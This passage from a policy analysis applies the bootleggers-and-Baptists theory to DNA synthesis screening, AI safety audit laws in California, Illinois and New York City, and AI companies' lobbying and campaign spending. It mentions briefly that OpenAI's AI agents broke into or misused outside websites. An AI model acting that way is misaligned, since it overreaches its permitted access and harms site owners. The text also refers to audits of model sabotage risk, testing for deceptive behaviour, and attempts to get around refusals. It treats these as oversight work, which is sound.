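Epstein and colleagues also describe a skeptical view that screening requirements are "largely performative" because research institutions already supervise their scientists. This objection is stronger against NSTM-6 than against the pending bills, because NSTM-6 applies to federally funded researchers, who already work under the most supervision, and leaves out many private buyers who have less. The policy can still improve security if suppliers decide to screen everyone, but it does not require them to.

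Some supporters want limits too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins backed the 2010 guidance, partly because it would cost little, and argued against stricter oversight at the time. She testified for the Maryland bill in 2021. 王 reports that after the new policy appeared, she called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Someone interested only in protecting the screening business would probably not recommend spending the money elsewhere.

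### What would make supporters let go

Sentinel Bio has said publicly that it might stop giving priority to screening. The day after the White House released NSTM-6, it published *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), which acknowledges that screening could become less robust as technology changes. Sentinel Bio promises in the post to adapt even if it means "deprioritizing interventions that we have historically championed".

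They also give Sentinel goals that outsiders could check. By 2030 they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They want legitimate customers to still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. Governments never set comparable targets for anti-money-laundering rules.

The same post announces a new program covering contract research companies, automated laboratories, and materials such as live pathogens. Sentinel also wants better ways to pass warnings to the police. Sentinel admits that screening has limits, so a group that wants to prevent attacks should look at other safeguards, though one could also see the expansion as a small field looking for more to regulate. The expansion may also make screening easier to give up, because staff who can move to other projects have less to lose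 than a compliance specialist whose knowledge applies to a single rule.

Sentinel promised to reconsider if screening stopped working well, but the promise doesn't cover the threat becoming smaller. The group also made the promise before having to act on it. A company that sells screening software would find such a promise harder to make because it would lose its product, whereas a charity can move its budget to another cause.

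The evidence on the present threat is mixed, as the June letter concedes. The letter cites research in which AI systems answered technical laboratory questions better than virologists with doctorates, and its signatories expect further progress to make biological weapons easier to build. But skeptics have long argued that novices can't misuse biology without laboratory skill, which people learn mostly by practice. In the one randomized trial of novices in a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues published in 2026, access to AI models from mid-2025 brought no clear improvement. RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio later analyzed transcripts from the trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This suggests that lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so the trial is good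 evidence about the models it tested but weaker evidence about the danger in 2026 or later.

None of this shows that the assessed threat has fallen. The trial measured how much AI helped novices, but the case for screening dates from 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and also concerns people who need no help from AI. The White House has just issued a stricter policy, so it has not concluded that the danger has declined either. The full requirement does not begin until October 2027. Until credible experts judge the threat smaller or screening less useful, nobody can observe whether the policy's supporters keep it in place anyway.

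The first review is due by late 2030 if officials count from the date of issue. By then NIST should have test results from tools and suppliers. The case would begin to fit Yandle's theory if those results were poor, groups such as Sentinel had turned to other issues, and vendors still persuaded officials to keep the requirement. Officials might also keep it because they had improved the tools or feared blame for an attack after ending it.

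### Putting the four questions to DNA screening

DNA suppliers earn their income by selling DNA, and screening is an expense that a universal rule would make easier to bear. Companies that sell screening tools depend on screening for their income, more so as requirements become stricter, but free tools limit what they can charge. Nonprofit groups rely on donors who care about the issue.

Suppliers have formed consortia, endorsed bills and signed the June letter to obtain a rule. The 2006 consortium openly intended to lobby. The evidence on the vendors is a clear motive and a brochure, which is not enough to show political action. AI executives signed a request that would cost their companies little.

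The campaign has moral allies with serious reasons for concern, including public health researchers, former national security officials and Nobel laureates. Many of them supported screening before the current AI companies existed. Suppliers and advocates cooperate openly, though suppliers want equal treatment of competitors and some advocates want controls well beyond DNA orders.

The rule has not yet faced a fall in threat or value, so its ability to outlast one is untested. Its history so far shows the coalition's limits as well as its strength. Suppliers and advocates could not keep the 2024 framework in place when a new president withdrew it, or make the White House meet its own 90-day deadline. The policy that finally replaced it was stricter, but the president who ordered it had already called for stronger enforcement in May 2025, a year before the AI executives signed their letter.

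## AI safety auditors and the laws that create their market

Outside evaluators were testing advanced AI models before any general law required it, much as DNA suppliers screened orders before they had to. In 2026 several American states and the federal government took steps that could turn this small, mostly voluntary activity into a regulated business. Some of the new laws determine who may sell AI audits, and others require someone to buy them.

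In an AI safety audit, a third party examines an AI developer's systems and safety practices. The most important potential clients are frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### What an AI safety audit checks

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a thorough audit should verify the developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with the law, its own policies and industry best practice. The audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior, such as an AI system deleting important files; theft of models or user data; and harm to users, such as emotional dependence.

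Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Someone with an ordinary account can try to get around the refusals. An auditor with deeper access could test a version of the model without its safeguards to learn how much harm it could do. The auditor could also check whether the company notices a user who splits a suspicious project across several accounts, and ask employees whether managers rushed the safety team.

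Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, the auditor needs more private information and must examine the whole organization. An auditor at level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

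In their view, one of the first level 1 audits was a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined the methods and evidence Anthropic used in a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

At the start of 2026, most outside testing was less thorough than that. Evaluators had a few weeks at most, and often only days. Developers sometimes changed a model during the test, which invalidated earlier results. Outsiders rarely if ever saw the training data. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

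### A small field that needs developers and donors

Most of the private organizations that evaluate frontier models are specialized nonprofits. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior in models, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce studies what happens inside a model. Other specialists, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, test whether safeguards can withstand attack. The British and American governments have their own testing institutes. Accounting firms also work in this field through SOC 2 reports, which are long-established audits of a company's data security and cover few of the dangers specific to AI.

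Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By comparison, the banks in a single study employed 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work.

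Private evaluators rely on a mix of donations and payments from AI developers. A nonprofit that charges no fee still depends on developers for access to their next models. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose that access, so even an unpaid one has a reason to soften its conclusions.

Dependence on fees adds to the pressure on auditors when they have few clients. An auditor with 500 clients that pay $20,000 each loses 0.2 percent of its revenue when one leaves, while an auditor with five frontier developers that pay $2 million each loses 20 percent. Brundage and colleagues partly blame the Enron scandal on reliance on a few large clients.

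People also move between AI developers and the auditing field. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Such experience is useful because few outsiders know how developers make decisions, but it can also make an auditor too ready to accept a former employer's views. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves in either direction.

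*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organizations that could gain from its proposals. These organizations include METR, Apollo, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. Other authors, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from universities. Not every author endorsed every claim. The possible conflicts of interest are a reason to check the argument carefully, but most people who know how to audit AI would have similar ones.

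### Licensing the supply of audits

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires an AI company to get an audit, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Such an audit examines the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial or other interest that would be expected to impair their judgment. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client during the previous 12 months. This last rule addresses people who move from a developer to an auditor, but an auditor who hopes for a job at the client may be just as reluctant to criticize it.

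SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

The two laws give some existing businesses an advantage. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting certain independence and reporting requirements. SB 813 lets companies reuse parts of earlier work, such as SOC 2 reports, if that work meets substantially similar requirements. This saves companies from paying twice for the same check, and it also helps firms that already sell those reports. Stigler listed control over entry among the things an industry wants from the state. Accountants' letters to the legislature could show whether they lobbied for these clauses.

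SB 813 encourages demand for audits through the courts. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might therefore buy an audit to show that it took reasonable care.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to carry them out faster. The bill had given the state until January 1, 2028, to set up the system for IVOs, according to CalMatters. The order requires the application rules by May 1, 2027. It also asks experts to advise by November 16, 2026, on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. Those measures could create much more work for auditors than the registry does.

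California did create an audit requirement for a narrower group the day after it passed the licensing laws. SB 1119 requires companies that operate companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary on Mondaq. WilmerHale also counts California as the third state with an official framework for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia, although the other guide calls California the first.

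### Requiring someone to buy

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028. This gives evaluators customers, which a license alone does not. The market is still small because only a few companies train frontier models. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the law would create $30 million in annual revenue, less than a tenth of what accounting firms could lose under the SEC's proposal to exempt more companies from attestation.

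Those few contracts could still matter a lot to the auditors. METR or Apollo could hire staff and invest in new tools if it knew developers would have to buy an audit each year. Repealing the law a decade later would threaten an established profession, as in Tullock's transitional gains trap.

The federal government has made a weaker promise, a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company that breaks the accord may be embarrassed, but that possibility does not give an auditor a guarantee of income to borrow against.

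The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements, before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system such as one that sorts job applications. The company may do the check itself for many of these systems, but a government-approved outside certifier must check others, including AI in some medical devices.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, where the duties were originally due in August 2027. Certifiers that had already hired staff for that work would have had an obvious reason to object, but their interest did not prevent the delay. Their replies to the European Commission's consultations and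 their entries in the EU's lobbying register would show whether they objected.

Frontier models come under a separate EU code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must get independent evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Demand for audits therefore depends partly on the supply of auditors, since a shortage could excuse a developer from being audited.

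### How California's bill lost its immunity clause

SB 813 was originally much more favorable to developers and certifiers. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in 2025 would have protected certified AI products from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Private organizations approved by the state attorney general would have issued the certificates.

Fathom sponsored the bill, and the committee described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of those organizations. In California, a sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes a bill and helps a legislator promote it. Fathom was therefore asking for a law that would create demand for a service it hoped to provide. This is the clearest evidence of a would-be AI auditor acting as a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, though it doesn't show that profit was Fathom's main motive.

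Twenty-one individuals supported that version. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, among others, opposed it. Lawyers who represent injured people had money at stake too, because they would lose business if certified companies became immune. They also had a strong argument, since anyone hurt by a certified product would have had no claim for the injury.

To illustrate what the immunity could have been worth, suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages (the figures are invented). A certificate that blocks every claim is worth up to $50 million, so the developer will pay $3 million for it. If an audit only helps persuade courts to award 5 percent less, it is worth $2.5 million, and the developer will not pay $3 million for it.

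The committee passed the bill 10–0 in April 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission to oversee auditors, and Fathom was still listed as its source. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for companies that go well beyond it. IVOs would be the "super-auditors" able to assess companies against the second set.

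Fathom won official recognition for auditors, but the final law has no mandate and leaves out the immunity, which would have done most to make companies hire them. Bri Treece of Fathom also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. If Fathom applied to become an IVO, that would show it still wants to do the work itself.

Other supporters were not selling audits. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, pointed out that the governor's expert panel on AI had recommended independent evaluations the year before. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", nearly the same phrase that Brundage and colleagues use (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Legislators and would-be auditors made the same argument, as Yandle would expect, and it is a good argument regardless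 of who makes it.

Illinois may provide a more direct test, because SB 315 includes the mandate that California left out. People and groups can record their position on a bill by filing a witness slip with the legislature. These slips would show whether auditing organizations asked for yearly audits and which developers and business groups resisted.

### New York City's missing audits

A law that requires audits may still produce few of them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check its results every year for differences by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

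The audit compares how often each group advances. If 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women advance to an interview, the women's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to report the ratio but sets no minimum. Illinois, by contrast, has required employers to give notice and prohibited discriminatory uses of AI since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

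*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for compliance with the New York law five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and the required notice to applicants from only 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies using identical software can plausibly decide that the law applies to only one of them. Some employers may not use such software, and others may have sent notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

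Employers also had reasons not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an audit costs a hypothetical $20,000, an employer concerned only with the fine will skip it unless the chance of paying the full amount is above about 3.7 percent. Publishing a bad result could also lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

The audits that employers did publish may give too favorable a picture. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year looking for them and collected 116, which covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Most reported nothing to suggest a ratio below 0.8. But many applicants had not given their race or sex, and including them could often have brought the ratio below 0.8.

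Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so women advance at 0.8 times the men's rate. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and 5 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, then 45 of 150 women advanced, or 30 percent, and the true ratio is 0.6. That is an extreme assumption, but an auditor who drops these applicants cannot rule it out.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. It also reports that when auditors called the city's helpline with complaints about hiring software, 75 percent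 of the calls never reached the department. The department also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary of the findings on the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

New York City's Local Law 144 created some business for auditors. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) shows that the city was meeting with an "audit industry" two months before enforcement began. Auditors also commented on the draft rules, and some firms that do these audits have since proposed changes to the requirements. But Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. The law left important terms vague, including what counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers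 largely interpreted it for themselves.

The Comptroller's criticism may bring in more business than the original law did. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, and DLA Piper advised employers to list their hiring software, get a proper audit and consider having outside lawyers review it. The advice is sensible, and it would also earn fees for law firms like DLA Piper.

Illinois should find it easier to see who has complied, because frontier developers are few and well known. OpenAI can hardly deny that it trains large models, whereas an employer can say that a recruiter made the real decision. The quality of the audits is harder to judge. Unless someone checks the auditors, a frontier developer could satisfy a weak law by buying a narrow or superficial audit each year.

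### Whether auditors should be private or public

Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public supervision. They argue that outsiders can challenge assumptions that a developer's own staff no longer notice, and have no stake in a product launch. An auditor that works for several developers can also pass on what it learns about good safeguards. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

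Part of their evidence comes from the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. This supports outside testing, but it is weaker evidence for private auditors. The authors argue that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, yet by their own figures the British institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo have employees. A stronger reason for private auditors is that without them, one government agency would hold all the power to judge AI companies.

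They also admit that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud and can turn into box-ticking. They propose a body like the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. The PCAOB recently had its budget cut and some of its standards withdrawn, which suggests that such a body would need protection from similar changes.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give governments a larger role. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were expensive to verify. Governments, for example, are involved at every stage of aviation auditing but only oversee the private auditors who collect and judge security information for radio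 devices.

Advanced AI meets those conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests, such as those of a model's internal workings. Private firms could check security and management, as they already do in other industries. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for the work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows who audits each industry but does not measure how well they do it.

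*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set the required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each regulator would work out how to achieve it, and companies could choose which regulator to use.

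Hadfield and Clark think that having regulators compete to meet targets set by the government would solve two problems. Legislatures cannot write detailed technical rules fast enough, and the industry bodies that write them instead have no right to make moral choices for the public. Competition would reward regulators that find cheaper ways to meet the government's targets.

Competition could also favor lenient regulators. If one regulator demands six months of testing and another demands two weeks, a developer in a hurry will choose the second. The government would have to notice that the lenient regulator was missing its target and take away its license. That is feasible for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much harder for an AI disaster that has never happened, because a good regulator and a useless one could both report zero disasters for years.

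The proposal would also create the kind of constituency that Yandle's theory describes. The private regulators would depend on the legal requirement for every sale, and could fairly say that they protect the public. Clark's interest is less simple than Fathom's because his employer would have to buy the service, although a large developer could afford it more easily than a small one.

### Paying auditors so that they look hard

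The way a government pays auditors can undermine their work. Bova and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Both eyes open* with a mathematical model in which auditors choose whether to invest in good tools and AI companies choose whether to be safe. In the model, some companies behave safely only when they see that their auditor is good.

In a simplified version, good tools cost an auditor 1 unit, and the government pays *g* units per audit.

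- If every auditor gets *g*, a bad auditor earns *g* and a good one earns *g* − 1. Everyone chooses to be bad.
- If the government pays only when an auditor catches a company being unsafe, a good auditor scares its clients into behaving, catches nobody and loses 1. Good auditors leave the market.
- If the government pays *g* unless it later discovers that the auditor missed something, the good auditor earns *g* − 1. A bad auditor misses unsafe behavior, which comes to light with probability *q*, so it earns (1 − *q*)*g* on average. Being good pays better when *qg* is greater than 1.

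Bova and colleagues recommend the third arrangement, which they call "Vigilant Incentives". It works only if the government detects enough of the failures. When *q* is 0.1, the payment has to exceed ten times the cost of good tools. They also warn that if the risks are low, paying for more auditing may slow companies down for little benefit.

An auditor under this arrangement earns its full fee even in a year when it finds nothing wrong. It should, since the audit may be why nothing went wrong. But the auditor would also be paid if the danger had disappeared, and the government could not tell from its income or its clean reports whether the audits were preventing harm or were no longer needed.

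### The Gujarat pollution experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients. The state already required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own.

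Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to some factories to repeat the measurements.
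4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. An auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client to one who would not. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

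The factories' emissions then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its statewide rules.

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of industries. It shows that the same profession can produce honest or dishonest audits depending on who hires the auditors and who checks their work. It does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got them together. A government that copied only the central fund, without the repeat measurements, might get weaker results.

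Parts of the method would be hard to apply to AI. Engineers can measure a chimney's smoke again, but a second team can repeat an AI test only if the developer still has the same version of the model and lets them use it. Some of an auditor's conclusions, such as whether managers take safety seriously, are also matters of judgment. Random assignment needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors, and with so few AI specialists, it might send an expert on deception to assess biological risks.

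The central fund is easier to copy. Brundage and colleagues mention a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, and payment by insurers as ways to make auditors less dependent on their clients. They do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

Suppose six frontier developers each pay $5 million a year into a fund, and the fund pays three auditors $10 million each. An auditor that criticizes one developer no longer risks losing a client. But the auditors depend on the audit requirement as much as they did before, because if the state repeals it, the fund closes and each auditor loses the whole $10 million.

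Paying auditors from a fund might even make them bolder defenders of the audit requirement. An auditor whose clients choose it may hesitate to campaign for longer and more expensive audits, because that would annoy the clients. The fund removes that restraint. Payment by insurers would create a different incentive, since an insurer that found the audits useless for predicting losses would want to stop buying them. That check would disappear if insurers were also legally obliged to require an audit.

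### The four questions for AI auditors

Few AI safety evaluators yet depend on a legal requirement for their income. Most of their money comes from donors and from developers that hire them voluntarily. Companies that audit hiring software in New York depend more directly on a legal requirement. Illinois could make frontier AI auditors similarly dependent from 2028, though accounting firms would be the least dependent because they have so much other work.

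Fathom sponsored SB 813, and evaluators have argued publicly for wider auditing. Both are efforts to create a market. AI auditors have had few rules to defend so far. The postponement in Europe was the first obvious occasion to defend one, but evidence from lobbying records is needed to show whether they did.

The auditors have moral allies who do not sell audits, including legislators, academics and civil rights groups. *Auditing the Audits*, whose authors include two American Civil Liberties Union employees, criticizes New York's audits as inadequate and argues that the law should require better ones, which would also mean more work for auditors. Such allies may support the rule while creating difficulties for the firms that profit from it.

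No AI audit rule has outlasted a fall in the assessed threat. California's governor asked for stronger controls on frontier developers within days of licensing auditors. New York's law has survived serious doubts about its value, but the Comptroller's complaint was that the city enforced it badly, and nothing suggests that auditors kept it in force.

A few years of audits in Illinois could help show whether auditors are acting out of concern for safety or for income. If the yearly audits turned up few problems, legislators might propose auditing low-risk developers every three years instead, which would cut auditors' work for those developers by two-thirds. The auditors' testimony on the proposal, and whether they could point to problems that less frequent audits would have missed, would help distinguish the two motives.

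## AI developers as supporters and opponents of safety rules

Some frontier developers have asked governments to regulate them, even though frontier developers will have to pay for the audits that Illinois requires. Critics suspect that these companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. The companies' actions since 2023 fit that suspicion poorly. They fit better with a wish for moderate rules that would replace or prevent stricter ones, although the companies differ and some of their concern is probably real.

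### The charge against the large companies

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought Yandle's theory into the AI debate in a June 2023 essay published by the firm. He argued that sincere believers in an AI disaster were giving cover to companies that wanted protection from competition. He cited as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks then grew much larger, though he did not show that the act was the reason.

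Andreessen also counted professional AI safety researchers as bootleggers, because they earn salaries for raising the alarm. By that standard he is an interested party too, since his firm, a16z, invests in technology start-ups that would rather not pay for compliance. Fortune (2023) reports that he repeated the comparison on a podcast his firm sponsors. In a later article, a16z gave the same theory as its reason for building a political program. His stake doesn't make him wrong, and he himself wrote that people should judge the arguments on their merits.

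Yandle made a more cautious version of the charge in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI systems. Microsoft and Google soon supported regulation as well. Yandle allowed that Altman's motives might be altruistic, but a company that helps write the standards for everyone else gains a first-mover advantage. Yandle worried most about permanent collaboration, in which companies test products alongside regulators, learn what their competitors are building and lose the incentive to surprise them.

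The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to regulation, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to support safety rules. Five or six companies have taken turns leading the market, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. Companies under that much pressure would benefit from rules that burdened their rivals. This establishes a motive, but R Street does not trace any particular AI rule to a company's lobbying.

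### What the companies did

Critics of the industry compiled much of the early record of AI developers' positions on safety rules. The AI Now Institute, which opposes the concentration of power in AI companies, covers the dispute over California's SB 1047. Tech Policy Press describes OpenAI's lobbying in Europe.

| Date | Action | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks for an agency to license powerful AI systems | For |
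| By June 2023 | OpenAI lobbies to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act | Against |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047; Anthropic gives it hesitant support | Divided |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed | For |
| 2026 campaign | Donors connected with AI companies fund groups on both sides | Divided |
| June 2026 | OpenAI proposes compulsory federal testing and an end to state laws on the same risks | For, with limits |
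| September 9, 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules and endorses four California bills | For |
| September 2026 | Anthropic also supports the California audit laws; the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposes them | Divided |
| September 29, 2026 | Six technology companies sign the voluntary White House accord | Voluntary rules only |

SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI lobbied against it 15 months after Altman had told senators that regulation was essential. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic said it was not certain of this. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI's opposition is consistent with a business avoiding an expense, because the bill would have cost it money without burdening small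 competitors.

SB 53, which passed a year later, requires certain developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News. OpenAI now lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law among the state laws it supports, though supporting a law after it has passed takes much less effort than helping to pass it.

The campaign donations are better evidence because they cost the donors money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, said it spent more than $63 million. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped fund Public First.

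OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among Leading the Future's largest named donors, giving $25 million together (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in 2025. Andreessen, who had accused large AI companies of wanting heavy regulation, was therefore funding the same campaign against it as the president of one of those companies. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI itself as a backer of the super PACs, but Brockman's gift was personal, and he may not share all of his company's views.

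Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest contest in a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but OpenAI now says it supports the law he wrote. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained about this kind of contradiction in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, saying he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

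The industry's side became more cautious as the election approached. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By Sledge's count, the two largest networks put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Brockman also withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report repeated in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

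### OpenAI's change of position in September

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company wanted Congress to require testing, independent assessment, security measures and incident reports. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it was now supporting, and attributed its new position to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Euronews called the change a U-turn in its headline (*OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026).

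OpenAI made the announcement after several of its AI agents had broken into or misused outside websites. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The incidents could have persuaded its managers that the danger was real, that they needed to reassure investors and legislators, or both.

OpenAI's endorsements of the four bills are weaker evidence than its call for a federal law. The California legislature had already passed all four when OpenAI endorsed them, and Newsom signed the two audit bills the same day. One of the other two, AB 1864, would place its duties on DNA suppliers, which do not include OpenAI.

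The Business Software Alliance's opposition to the audit laws shows that the technology industry was divided. Frontier developers already pay for outside tests or give evaluators access, so official standards for auditors would change little for them. A company that sells payroll software may have no such arrangement. This split looks more like Yandle's theory than any other part of the record does, since companies with audits supported the rules and companies with less experience of them objected. But the California laws don't require either kind of company to buy an audit.

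### Who escapes the rules

In the American proposals for frontier AI, the detail that matters most for Yandle's theory is a threshold that exempts small developers.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). If one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach that threshold. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour per chip would cost about $56 million, more than many start-ups earn in a year.

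Some bills add a revenue threshold. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, used the same computing limit but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

To see how much an exemption matters, suppose that testing, reports and an audit cost every developer $5 million a year:

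| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost if developers below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $50 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |

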